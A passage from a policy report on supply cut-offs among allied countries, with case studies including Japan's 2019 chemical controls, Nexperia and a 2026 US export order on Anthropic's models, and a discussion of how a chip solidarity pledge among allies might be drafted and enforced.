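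Japan's trade ministry, METI, acted under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, which it has since used to control exports of chipmaking machines to China. All three chemicals were already on international control lists, according to JIIA's *Research Group on Economy-Security Linkages #9* (2021), so requiring licences for them was not unusual in itself. In August Japan also decided to remove South Korea from its "white list" of preferred trading partners, which let METI demand licences for many more products. South Korea got more than half of its imports of 707 of these products from Japan, and had no other foreign supplier for 82, according to Haggard and Kim's *Disrupting Supply Chains*. METI did not use this wider power, but Korean companies had to plan for the possibility that it would.

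METI said it had found "inappropriate cases" in South Korea's handling of the chemicals, according to *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2024), and that trust between the two countries had been "significantly harmed", as the news agency BSS reported at the time. Much of the press saw the measures as retaliation for a 2018 ruling in which South Korea's Supreme Court ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans for forced labour during the Second World War. Japan considered that claim settled by a 1965 treaty.

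The complete stoppages were fairly short. METI granted the first individual licence on 8 August, five weeks after Japan tightened the rules. Haggard and Kim report that photoresist exports resumed in August and fluorinated polyimide exports in September, but that Japan approved no exports of liquid hydrogen fluoride until mid-November, more than four months after the change.

Makioka and Zhang compared Japan's exports of the three chemicals to South Korea with its exports of similar products and its sales to other countries. To see how often chance could produce the same result, they repeated the calculation 1,000 times, each time pretending that Japan had restricted something else. They estimate that exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea fell by 96.8% in the third quarter of 2019, and these exports had not recovered in 2021. They found no large fall in the other two chemicals, but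 one could easily be missed in the trade statistics. The only photoresist Japan had restricted was the type used in EUV lithography, which makes up less than 1% of its customs category by quantity.

An effect on chip production is much harder to find. South Korea exported fewer chips in the last quarter of 2019, but demand for memory was weak that year, and Makioka and Zhang do not consider the evidence conclusive. Haggard and Kim found no statistically significant change in the profitability of Korean chip companies between the third quarters of 2018 and 2019. In a September 2019 survey of 1,051 Korean manufacturers, 77.8% expected no effect on their business. The chipmakers were more worried, and 60% expected disruption at their subcontractors.

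South Korea coped partly by buying from other countries. Imports of hydrogen fluoride from the United States and Taiwan rose, and the value of photoresist imports from Belgium increased more than tenfold from a small base. Some of the new supply was still tied to Japan. Samsung reportedly bought its Belgian photoresist from a joint venture of the Japanese company JSR, and Makioka and Zhang suggest in a shorter account of their research that some Japanese hydrogen fluoride may have reached South Korea through the United States.

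The Korean government also announced 7.8 trillion won (about $6 billion) over seven years to promote domestic production of these chemicals and other strategic goods. *Firm Responses to Export Controls* (Baek, Hayakawa and Park, 2026) finds that Korean companies able to make the restricted materials expanded production capacity but did not spend more on research. They probably already knew most of what they needed. A country that lost access to EUV machines could not respond this way, because only ASML knows how to build them.

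Japanese suppliers lost business and had not regained it a year later. The Asia Business Daily's *[One Year After Japan's Export Restrictions] No Major Damage Reported* puts South Korea's monthly imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride at $680,000, down from $5.29 million in June 2019. These imports were tiny compared with South Korea's chip exports, which made up about a fifth of its total exports.

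The dispute ended as relations between the two governments improved. On 16 March 2023, the day their leaders met in Tokyo, South Korea announced that Japan would lift the restrictions on the three chemicals after 44 months and that Seoul would withdraw its World Trade Organization complaint in return (South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Japan to lift restrictions on export of 3 chip components to Korea*, 2023). Japan's trade minister said the next day that the measures "have not been lifted" yet, and METI continued to present the dispute as a question of how well South Korea managed its own export controls. South Korea completed the withdrawal on 23 March (The Korea Times, 2023) and returned to Japan's preferred list on 21 July, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2023). The timing suggests that politics mattered at least as much as the handling of chemicals.

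### Nexperia, 2025

Nexperia, a Netherlands-based company owned by the Chinese group Wingtech, makes simple, cheap chips for cars' airbags, lights and power systems. In early October 2025 China's commerce ministry barred the company and its subcontractors from exporting components from China. More than 70% of Nexperia's chips go through China for assembly, testing or packaging, so the ban affected most of its output.

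Tan (2026), in *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination*, traces the ban to decisions by two other governments. The United States had put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024. In September 2025 it introduced the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by a listed one, including Nexperia. At the end of that month the Dutch government used rarely invoked Cold War emergency powers to take control of Nexperia's Dutch operations. The chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, lost his post soon afterwards, and an independent administrator took over Wingtech's voting rights.

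The Dutch government denied acting because of American pressure. But according to court documents, Dutch officials had told Nexperia that the United States might exempt it from the restrictions if it removed Zhang. China replied with its own export controls and told Nexperia's staff in China to ignore orders from the Netherlands.

China's ban lasted about four weeks before the ministry eased it on 1 November. By late October, Volvo and Volkswagen were warning that factories might soon have to close. Those warnings show how exposed the companies were, but not how many cars Europe failed to build. The shortage outlasted the ban, because European carmakers did not find a workaround until January 2026. They could not use similar but uncertified chips from other companies, because car parts have to meet very high reliability standards.

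The worst of the crisis ended when Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a truce at the end of October. The United States postponed the Affiliates Rule for a year, and China paused some controls on rare earths. China eased the ban on Nexperia's exports within days. The Dutch government later gave up its control of the company as a gesture of goodwill.

The company remains divided. In September 2026 a Chinese court froze Nexperia assets worth 2.1 billion yuan (about $300 million), according to Yicai Global's *Wingtech Secures Freeze on Dutch Chipmaker Nexperia’s China Assets Amid Control Battle*. Two months later Nexperia sued Wingtech, Nexperia's own Chinese unit and Zhang for an estimated $2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026) reports that Nexperia accuses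 them of building a competing supply chain in China.

On 11 November an Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to drop certain claims in China or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the order has no force in China, according to the state-run Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the court-appointed officials who oversee Nexperia are now looking for investors. The damage to the business has lasted more than a year, although the export ban was over in a month.

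China and the Netherlands are trading partners rather than allies, so China's ban is less relevant to the fear behind a solidarity pledge than Japan's action was. The American role is closer to that fear. The United States gave Dutch officials some warning of a rule that would hit a company in their country, but the allies had no joint plan for China's response.

### Anthropic's models, June 2026

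On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, unless it obtained a licence. Anthropic had released them three days earlier. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for selected partners working on cyber-defence. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own employees, with no exception for citizens of allied countries.

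The department used the same body of law that governs chip exports. Its letter cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and a BIS rule on exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). BIS can send a company this type of letter, known as an "is informed" letter, without publishing a rule or asking for comments, and the letter takes effect immediately. The government had used such letters to block chip sales to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

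Mayer Brown considers two parts of the order especially novel. First, it treated using a model over the internet as an export, although BIS had long advised that remote access to software was not one. Second, the department used the rule on military intelligence, which concerns particular countries such as China and Russia, to require a licence for every foreign person. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's powers.

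The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon" and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputes this, saying that the weakness was narrow, the flaws it exposed were minor, and other public models could find them too. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the danger. The government was already in a bitter dispute with the company over military uses of its models, and some critics saw the order as punishment.

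Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept working, which limited the disruption because customers could return to what they had been using a few days before. A British member of parliament said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5, but nobody has published a good estimate of the losses.

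Access returned in stages, starting with American organisations. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that on 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Foreign employees of those organisations could use it too. A French engineer at an approved American company could therefore have had access while the French government did not.

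The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The company also promised the US government earlier access to new models and a large amount of computing power for testing. Anthropic's foreign partners in the cyber-defence programme were still waiting for Mythos 5 when the controls ended. Allied governments seem to have had little say in the terms on which their citizens regained access.

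Britain asked for an exemption from the US controls on Anthropic's AI models during the G7 summit in France, but the United States refused, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). President Macron said France would not buy American models if "overnight, you can just flip the switch". He also talked to AI companies about how foreign users might get access through trusted partners, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). The European Commission said more mildly that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026).

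Others warned about dependence more generally. *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (Axios, 2026) quotes Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, as saying, "It is never a good idea to have one option." *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports similar calls in France, Finland and Germany for Europe to develop its own AI, and one proposal to pool computing power with countries such as Canada and Australia.

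Governments sought closer ties with Washington despite the anger. The Netherlands and the EU joined Pax Silica while the order still barred their citizens from the two models.

The episode shows how quickly the United States can use its export law against allies, but it is a poor guide to the effects of losing chip supplies. Anthropic could switch off its models within hours because they run on computers it controls, whereas chips a country has already imported keep working after exports stop. Companies that rent chips in someone else's data centre are more exposed, since the operator can end their access almost as quickly as Anthropic did.

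### China's minerals, 2023 to 2025

Between August 2023 and April 2025, China began requiring export licences for a series of critical minerals, including gallium, germanium and rare earths. Like the United States with its own export controls, China cited national security, demanded detailed information from applicants and banned military uses, according to *Tech War 2.0* (Teer, 2025), a study for the EU's security research institute.

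China's main dispute was with the United States, but throughout 2025 it cut mineral exports to almost every country. Teer does not say why China did not limit the cuts to American buyers. One likely reason is that a German or Japanese trader could otherwise have resold the minerals to an American company. The United States gives much the same reason for requiring chip licences in South-East Asia.

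The mineral shortages disrupted American civilian and defence industries, as well as production in Europe and elsewhere. Teer argues that they also made the US government back down. During 2025 Trump lowered tariffs, allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 to China again and postponed the Affiliates Rule. The shortages probably contributed to all three decisions, but Nvidia had also lobbied hard for the H20, so it is hard to tell how much Chinese pressure influenced that one.

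On 9 October 2025 China announced further rare-earth controls that would have applied to some goods made abroad, much as the foreign direct product rule does. After Trump and Xi met, China suspended these controls for 12 months but kept most of its earlier licensing system in place. The dispute had hurt Europe, which took no part in the negotiations that eased it.

Teer claims that China has deliberately kept the harm to Europe below the level that would make governments pay for alternative supplies, by releasing small amounts of minerals and holding out the prospect of more general licences. If he is right, gradual restrictions could leave buyers more dependent than sudden ones. South Korea began spending heavily on new suppliers within weeks of Japan's announcement, whereas Teer considers Europe's investment in its own mineral supply inadequate.

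### How often, how long and why?

The table separates the worst part of each stoppage from the formal restriction, because the two often lasted very different lengths of time.

| Case | Worst disruption | Formal restriction | Whom the measure targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's chemicals | Five weeks to over four months, depending on the chemical | 44 months | South Korea |
| Nexperia | About a month, with shortages until January 2026 | About a month | A Dutch company with a Chinese owner |
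| Anthropic's models | 19 days | 18 days | All foreign nationals |
| China's minerals | Much of 2025 | From August 2023, with most controls still in force at the end of 2025 | Mainly the United States, though nearly all buyers lost supply |

Only Japan singled out a friendly country. In the other cases, allies and trading partners lost supply because a government was worried about someone else, or because it wrote a measure too broadly to spare them. A country like the Netherlands may therefore be in more danger of being caught in a dispute between larger powers than of being deliberately cut off by an ally.

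Four episodes since July 2019 are too few to estimate how often governments cut off friendly countries. If the episodes happened at random and at a steady rate, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from one every nine months to one every seven years. Even that range understates the uncertainty, because the Nexperia and mineral episodes were parts of the same US–China dispute, and because these four are known through the public arguments they caused. A list like this may miss quieter cases, such as a ministry delaying a licence for an allied company. Three of the four cases peaked in 2025 or 2026, which could mean that governments are becoming more willing to cut off supplies, but it would take several more years to be sure.

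The short stoppages are slightly reassuring for owners of AI chips, because losing new deliveries for four months would mainly delay their expansion. But South Korea found other sources of hydrogen fluoride, and the carmakers eventually found a way round the Nexperia shortage. None of the cases tested a product that would take a decade to replace. A government that cut off EUV machines might hold out longer because the buyer had no other supplier, or give in sooner because its own country needed the chips made with those machines.

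The motives are difficult to identify because Japan, the United States and China all gave security reasons, and critics suspected other aims in each case. Some of the security concerns were probably genuine. Hydrogen fluoride has military uses, and an AI model that can find flaws in software could help an attacker. But a government that wants to pressure another country can give the same reasons, and the buyer often cannot check them.

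The cases also provide no evidence about cut-offs that governments considered and rejected. For example, Japan might have used its wider powers against South Korea if Korean companies had not been such important customers, but there is not enough public information to know. Without evidence of such decisions, nobody can tell how much the countries' dependence on one another already restrains them.

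## What would a solidarity pledge on chips say?

A solidarity pledge would commit the countries that supply AI chips, or the means of making them, not to cut one another off. The idea has no agreed text or identifiable author, and no government appears to have proposed it. The best guides to what a pledge might contain are a few related proposals and some older agreements on oil, gas and trade.

### The nearest published proposals

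*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that "AI bridge powers" build leading AI models together. These countries have good researchers, data and computing power, but not enough to keep up alone. The blueprint warns that a country relying on foreign AI could face worse service or be cut off completely. It would guarantee members access to the models they build together, but it makes no promises about chips.

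That is a large gap, because the plan needs many chips. The EU intends to build five "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 AI chips. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in a note that this assumes continued access to advanced hardware, much of which American companies sell. A pledge on chips would protect the supply their project depends on.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) comes closer. It includes a draft treaty for a US-led project to build AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. One benefit of membership is the "ability to purchase frontier chips", but the draft does not specify how many, or what happens if a member refuses to sell. Elsewhere, Forethought suggests that other countries could promise the United States a certain number of chips, or threaten to withhold processors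 and EUV machines to make it join. A solidarity pledge would rule out that threat. Forethought describes the note as work in progress that its author does not plan to pursue.

Other proposals contain parts of the idea:

- The Diplomat's *The Case for an Alliance of Semiconductor Producing Nations* (2023) suggests a "Semi7" group that would assess risks together and agree on export controls.
- Free Malaysia Today's *US-led Indo-Pacific nations to consider emergency chip stockpile* (2022) describes a plan for 14 countries to share chips and other vital supplies during wars and pandemics. Taiwan was not among them, as Lu, in *US might build emergency chip stockpile in Indo-Pacific, but Taiwan remains excluded*, points out.
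- Kilcrease and Gertz, of the think tank CNAS, propose an agreement on older types of chips. Members would keep their public procurement open to one another while restricting Chinese chips, which would protect sellers more than buyers.

### Three things to protect

The pledge would cover equipment, design IP and finished chips. Each needs a wider definition than its name suggests.

The pledge's definition of equipment has to include spare parts, software updates and visits from engineers. According to Dylan in *Challenges to Chokepoints*, some repairs, such as replacing the wiring around the nozzle of an EUV light source, depend on skills that engineers learn only from experience. If the pledge covered only the sale of machines, a government could still damage a factory by calling the engineers home.

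Design IP has to include EDA software, since a team that has lost its design tools can do little with a licensed processor core. In December 2022 the British company Arm refused to license one of its most powerful designs to China's Alibaba, according to the Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle*. China would be outside the pledge, but the case shows that a supplier can withhold technology without stopping any shipments.

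The pledge should define finished chips to include high-bandwidth memory. Otherwise South Korea could keep its promise on processors while withholding a part that nearly every AI processor needs.

The table gives estimates of the effects of a complete cut-off. The estimates are based on replacement times and licence terms, because no friendly country has lost any of these things for five years.

| | After a week | After a year | After five years |
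|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment, parts and servicing | Factories still run, but new machines do not arrive and some repairs wait | Output is lower and less reliable, and new plants stand unfinished | The country has fallen behind in manufacturing and still has no substitute for EUV |
| Design IP and EDA | Work continues under valid licences, but stops almost at once if the vendor ends access | Projects have missed their production dates, and some teams are partway through changing vendor | Designers have missed two to five design cycles unless they found other tools |
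| Finished chips | Existing data centres run normally | Expansion has stopped | Most of the country's chips are old, and competitors have far more computing power |

Losing access to new finished chips looks mild at first, but the gap grows each year. Suppose two countries each have 10,000 AI chips and plan to add 10,000 a year. If one is cut off, it has half as many chips as the other after one year and a sixth as many after five. If the computing power of new chips also doubles every two years, the country that was cut off has about 6% of the other's computing power after five years.

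Even with these wider definitions, the pledge would not have covered Japan's 2019 restrictions on chemicals or the United States' June 2026 restrictions on access to AI models. Adding chemicals would be fairly simple because they are physical goods that factories need, like spare parts. Adding AI models would turn an agreement about the supply chain into one about AI services, and probably fewer governments would sign it.

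### A promise not to cut members off

The weakest useful version of the pledge would stop member governments from blocking chip sales to other members. It would not require companies to sell, so a buyer at the back of TSMC's queue would be no better off.

Governments would have to decide whether the promise applied to existing restrictions. A "standstill" would ban only new ones, so the United States could keep the licences it introduced for Singapore in November 2026. A "rollback" would require it to remove them. A standstill is easier to agree on, but it rewards any government that tightens its rules just before signing.

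Trade law already contains much of this promise. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which binds members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), generally forbids bans and quotas on exports, but allows temporary restrictions to relieve critical shortages of essential products. Another exception covers products in short supply, under which all members are entitled to an "equitable share" of the international supply.

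The security exception is much wider. A government may take any action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including supply to armed forces and an "emergency in international relations". In 2019 a WTO panel ruled in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia that judges may check whether such an emergency exists. The United States rejects that view and says each government decides for itself. The WTO's appeals body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses a case can leave it unresolved by appealing.

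A pledge that merely repeated the GATT would add little. To be useful, it would need a narrower security exception and quicker rulings on disputes. It would also need to cover repairs and software licences, which fall largely outside the GATT because that agreement deals with goods.

### A promise to share in a shortage

The most detailed model is the *Agreement on an International Energy Program*, the 1974 treaty behind the International Energy Agency (IEA). Oil-importing countries drew it up after Arab producers embargoed the United States, the Netherlands and others. Members must hold emergency stocks, now equal to at least 90 days of net imports, and have plans to reduce consumption.

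The treaty has two main triggers. If the group as a whole loses 7% of its normal supply, every member must cut consumption by 7%, and a formula divides the available oil among them. The required cut rises to 10% if the loss reaches 12%. If a single member loses more than 7%, it bears the first 7% itself, and the others make up the rest in proportion to their consumption.

In principle, the single-country rule is easy to apply to chips. Suppose three members normally use 600,000, 300,000 and 100,000 AI chips a year, and the smallest loses 30,000 of its chips. It would bear 7,000 of the loss itself, and the other two would cover the remaining 23,000. The largest member would give up 15,333 chips and the middle one would give up 7,667, about 2.6% of normal use for each of the two.

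The IEA's staff decide whether a trigger has been reached. Their finding takes effect unless a special majority of members votes to stop it, so one reluctant government cannot block help by delaying.

A chip pledge would need a different baseline from the IEA's, which compares supply with consumption over four recent quarters. That works for oil because demand changes slowly, but demand for AI chips is growing so fast that a country could suffer a serious shortage without meeting such a test. If it bought 100,000 chips last year, ordered 150,000 this year and lost a quarter of the order, it would still receive 112,500, more than the year before. Confirmed orders would be a better baseline, if auditors checked whether buyers had inflated them.

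In practice, IEA members have relied on their oil stocks rather than the sharing formula. The IEA (2026) lists six collective actions since 1974. The latest and largest was in March 2026, when all 32 members agreed to make 400 million barrels available, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA launches record strategic oil release as Middle East war disrupts supply* (2026).

Chips are much harder to stockpile than oil. The Hoover Institution's *Conclusion and Discussion of Recommendations* (2023) says American industry uses far too many kinds, although it also says a limited reserve deserves further study. It proposes a 25% tax credit for companies that keep more than 45 days' worth of chips. That would suit carmakers, which use the same chip for years. There are far fewer kinds of AI processor, but they become outdated quickly, and nobody could use the stored ones during the present shortage.

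Members could share computing time instead. A data centre in Japan could run urgent work for a South Korean hospital within hours, without shipping anything. Abecassis and colleagues describe a French–British project on training models across several computing centres while each centre keeps control of its own data. Sharing computing time would help most with running finished models.

The EU's gas rules could be a model for deciding who gets help first. Under a 2017 regulation, a member state can ask its neighbours for "solidarity" gas only after exhausting its own emergency measures. The gas is for households and, in some cases, essential services such as hospitals. If necessary, a neighbour must supply these users before its own factories, and the country that asked must pay compensation. A chip pledge could similarly put hospitals and emergency services ahead of companies training commercial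 models. Officials would have to check how recipients used the computing power, because the same chips can serve either purpose.

Sharing also requires changes to national law. Under *Part B* of the U.S. Code, the American statute on the oil agreement, certain export restrictions do not prevent the United States from sending petroleum products to its partners, but only during an international energy emergency and after the treaty's allocation system is operating. Congress could write a similar exception for chips. Without one, a president might promise to share chips that another law required American companies to keep.

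Governments would need different tools at each stage of production. The European technology think tank interface examines how export restrictions, national reserves and priority orders would work for chips, factories, machines and chemicals separately. A priority order, which tells a manufacturer to serve one customer before others, can bring forward a delivery of finished chips but can't quickly get another EUV machine built.

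Less demanding commitments have already proved difficult. In 2022 the EU and the United States agreed to build an early-warning system for chip shortages and exchange information on subsidies. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2022) warns that governments find such general promises far easier to make than to carry out. Sharing chips would require far more detailed information, including what each large buyer had ordered and when it expected delivery.

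### A promise to respond together

Under the strongest version, members would act jointly when one of them was cut off from supplies. They could send that member replacements, compensate its companies or penalize the government responsible. That government might be another member or an outsider, such as China when it restricts mineral exports.

If the response included withholding chips or machines from a member, it would break the basic promise. The pledge would therefore need to make an exception for authorised countermeasures and limit them so that one cut-off did not lead to several more.

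The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, is the closest precedent. It applies when a foreign government uses or threatens trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state change a policy. The European Commission normally has up to four months to investigate. The Council, which represents national governments, then normally has eight weeks to decide whether coercion has occurred. The EU tries to negotiate before it retaliates with measures such as tariffs, export restrictions or limits on access to public contracts.

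The Centre for Future Generations' *Submission to the European Commission’s public consultation for the Chips Act* argues that this process is too slow for chips because it can delay action by nearly a year. The EU must also show that the other government is trying to influence EU policy. The Brussels think tank says it is unclear whether the instrument would apply if the United States restricted AI chips "on national security grounds".

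It proposes a separate mechanism for semiconductors. The Commission would prepare a menu of responses, and the Council would adopt the EU's position. The possible measures, from mildest to most severe, are:

1. limiting access to joint early-stage research
2. restricting licences for intellectual property
3. controlling exports of supplies and components, such as photoresists, etching gases, vacuum valves and optics
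4. suspending maintenance of installed ASML machines

The intermediate steps are the most useful part of this proposal. Europe's best-known option for retaliation is to stop exporting lithography machines, which would be far too severe a response to a two-month licensing delay. But milder measures can also hurt the wrong people. Holding back optics, for instance, might slow production of the AI chips that European buyers want.

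The Centre for Future Generations also wants governments to approve some triggers in advance, so that a Chinese blockade or invasion of Taiwan would automatically produce a response. This would save time and make the threat clearer. It would also commit governments before they knew the details of the crisis, so automatic measures should probably be limited to steps they could easily reverse.

Its solidarity fund would compensate European companies for losses caused by the EU's own response. ASML, for example, made a net profit of €5 billion on sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If a response blocked a tenth of ASML's sales for three months, the company would lose about €1.2 billion in revenue and €500 million in profit at that rate, less whatever it could sell elsewhere. A fund of a few billion euros could cover a short dispute, but not the loss of a major market for several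 years.

The companies concerned have shown some support for EU-level decisions. In a workshop with staff from ten leading European chip companies and research organisations, participants rated the desirability of the present system of national export controls at 2.78 out of 10 and that of a single EU system at 6.44. They also expected a single system to more than double Europe's bargaining power with the United States. The sample was small, and participants were judging a scenario rather than a draft law.

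A wider pledge would face a legal problem that the EU proposal partly avoids. CSIS found that allies' export control powers exist mainly to protect security and human rights. A government that used them to punish an ally for its trade policy might lose in its own courts. Members would probably have to pass new laws before promising a joint response.

### How the precedents compare

| Agreement | Trigger | What it requires or allows | Main weakness for chips |
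|---|---|---|---|
| IEA oil sharing | A 7% loss of supply, for the group or one member | Members cut demand and share oil by formula | Relies on stocks and steady demand |
| EU gas solidarity | A member state cannot supply protected customers | Neighbours supply gas in return for compensation | It is hard to tell which chips serve essential users |
| GATT | A government bans or limits exports | Members can challenge the restriction | Wide security exception and no working appeals body |
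| EU Anti-Coercion Instrument | A foreign government uses trade or investment pressure to change policy | The EU may retaliate | Slow, and requires evidence of intent |

None of these agreements covers all three promises. The IEA treaty is the best model for a numerical trigger and quick activation, while the GATT shows how much depends on the wording of the security exception.

### Possible clauses

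The terms below are illustrative drafting. No government has proposed them, and the numbers are only starting points.

| Clause | Not cutting members off | Sharing in a shortage | Responding together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Governments that control exports of equipment, design IP or chips | The same governments, if they report orders and deliveries | Those whose laws let them take part |
| Trigger | An official ban, or a licence refused or left undecided for 60 days | Deliveries to a member fall 15% below confirmed orders for a quarter | A panel finds a breach, or an outsider cuts off a member |
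| Notice | 90 days before a new restriction | Immediate warning of a likely shortage | 14 days for the other government to reverse its decision |
| Security exception | Named buyers only, with evidence, for six months at a time | Military orders stay outside the sharing formula | A member may refuse to join a measure but still pays into the fund |
| Re-export to China | The buyer may not resell the goods, or rent out computing power, beyond agreed limits | The same limits apply to shared chips | No response to a refusal that enforces these limits |
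| Arbitration | Interim ruling within 30 days | Independent audit of orders | The panel limits the size of the response |
| Exit | 12 months' notice, with five more years of servicing for machines already delivered | 12 months' notice, but no exit during a shortage | 12 months' notice, with no refund from the fund |

Japan's restrictions on South Korea show what difference such terms could make, if the pledge also covered chemicals. Japan gave three days' notice, while the pledge would have required 90. It approved its first individual licence within five weeks, inside the pledge's 60-day limit, but allowed no exports of liquid hydrogen fluoride for more than four months. Under the pledge, South Korea could have taken that delay to arbitration in early September 2019.

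### Who would belong

A pledge without the United States could cover Dutch lithography machines, Japanese chemicals and South Korean memory, but it could not guarantee access to Nvidia's chips. Even a promise from Taiwan would be incomplete, because the foreign direct product rule lets Washington restrict much of what TSMC makes. If the United States joined, the pledge would cover almost the whole supply chain, but Washington would have to accept limits on powers it now uses freely.

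Forethought leaves Taiwan out of its founding group to make Chinese participation more likely, though Taiwan could join later as "Chinese Taipei". The case for leaving Taiwan out of a chip pledge is much weaker, since China would not be a member and Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced logic chips. Governments that do not recognise Taiwan as a state could admit it as a separate customs territory, as the WTO did.

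Both the EU and its member governments would have to take part, because the EU is responsible for trade policy but the Dutch government decides whether ASML gets an export licence.

Some potential members would have little to withhold. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* recommends that Europe work with Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India. Japan and South Korea control chokepoints, and Britain has Arm, but Canada and India would mainly be buyers. They could instead contribute, for example, electricity, minerals or money for the solidarity fund.

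### Security and China

The security exception will probably be the hardest clause to agree on. If each government could decide for itself what security required, the pledge would have stopped few of the recent cut-offs. The draft above lets a government block particular buyers but not a whole member country. The United States could refuse to supply a Singaporean company suspected of smuggling, but it could not require a licence for every Singaporean-owned buyer.

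American officials could reasonably object that smugglers set up new companies faster than investigators can name them. A compromise would allow a countrywide restriction for 30 days in an emergency, after which the government would have to persuade the panel to extend it. The panel would need a way to examine secret evidence, perhaps through members with security clearance.

At a minimum, the clause on China must let suppliers stop a member from passing their chips to China or renting out the chips' computing power to Chinese users, or the pledge would open a route around existing controls. A stricter clause would require every member to adopt the same controls on its own products. That would bring the ASML dispute into the pledge, and Washington could argue that the Netherlands had lost its protection by servicing machines in China. According to IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid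 ASML export control row*, the United States and the Netherlands have not settled that dispute through Pax Silica, whose declaration promises only an effort to provide access. The narrower clause therefore seems more practical.

The Centre for Future Generations suggests a possible bargain between the two positions. When Europe restricts its companies' exports for shared security, it could ask for a guaranteed supply of chips in return. The Netherlands would then get something for the sales ASML gives up, and the United States would have a better case for asking the Dutch to give up more.

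### Leaving the pledge

The IEA treaty lets a country leave with 12 months' notice. For finished chips, a year would give buyers time to bring forward some orders. It would be too short for equipment, because a factory depends on a machine's manufacturer for as long as it uses the machine. Under the draft, servicing would therefore continue for five years after a member leaves. Design licences would need similar protection, so that a team could at least finish the chip it was designing and have it manufactured.

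## Would governments keep such a pledge?

A government might sign a solidarity pledge in a calm year and want to break it during the next shortage. An arbitration panel could rule against that government but could not make it ship the chips. The pledge would then depend on whether the other members could convince the government that they would retaliate, even if doing so hurt them too.

### A model of retaliation

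The numbers in this model are invented and in arbitrary units. Suppose a state would gain 10 by cutting off a member of the pact. Four other members supply things the state needs, such as lithography machines or memory, and each can impose a loss of 4 on it by withholding them. If all four withhold them, the state loses 16 and has no reason to go ahead.

But retaliation also costs each supplier c, because its companies lose sales. Each supplier values the pact's survival at v, since it may need the pact's protection later. A supplier therefore gains v − c by retaliating rather than letting the pact collapse. The state can buy off a supplier by offering it slightly more than v − c, perhaps as a tariff cut or an exemption from chip licences.

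For each supplier, the state will choose whichever is cheaper, accepting the loss of 4 or paying v − c. The pledge deters it only if:

4 × the smaller of 4 and (v − c) > 10

With v = 4 and c = 3, the state can buy off each of the four suppliers for 1. It pays 4 in total and keeps a net gain of 6, so the pledge fails. With v = 6 and c = 3, each supplier costs 3. Buying off all four would cost 12, more than the state's gain of 10, so the pledge holds. The suppliers can do the same damage in both cases, but the pledge fails in the first because they have too little reason to do it.

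Small changes can reverse either result:

| Case | v | c | Price of one supplier | Total cost to the state | Does the pledge hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members value the pact little | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | No |
| Members value it more | 6 | 3 | 3 | 12 | Yes |
| As above, but one supplier cannot retaliate | 6 | 3 | 3 | 9 | No |
| Four suppliers, and the state threatens each with a further loss of 2 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 4 | No |
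| Low value, but each supplier forfeits a deposit of 2 if it stays out | 4 | 3 | 3 | 12 | Yes |

The deposit works because a supplier that stays out loses it, so the state has to offer 2 more. A fund that paid 2 of each supplier's costs would have the same effect by reducing c from 3 to 1. If the fund made the threat believable, it would rarely have to pay.

The model optimistically assumes that each supplier thinks the pact will collapse unless it takes part. A supplier that expects the other three to save the pact can stay out, avoid the cost and still be protected. To prevent this, the members would need to agree in advance on each one's share of the response, and to exclude any that did nothing.

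### What the Netherlands gained from a monopoly

ASML is the best real test because no other company makes EUV lithography machines. Dylan, who formerly led policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, interviewed senior former American and Dutch officials about their negotiations between 2022 and 2024 over sales of older immersion machines to China. He coded their answers on questions such as whether the Dutch would have acted on the same timetable without American pressure. Dylan treats ASML as a "most likely" case, meaning that if even this monopoly gave a government little influence, weaker chokepoints would probably give less.

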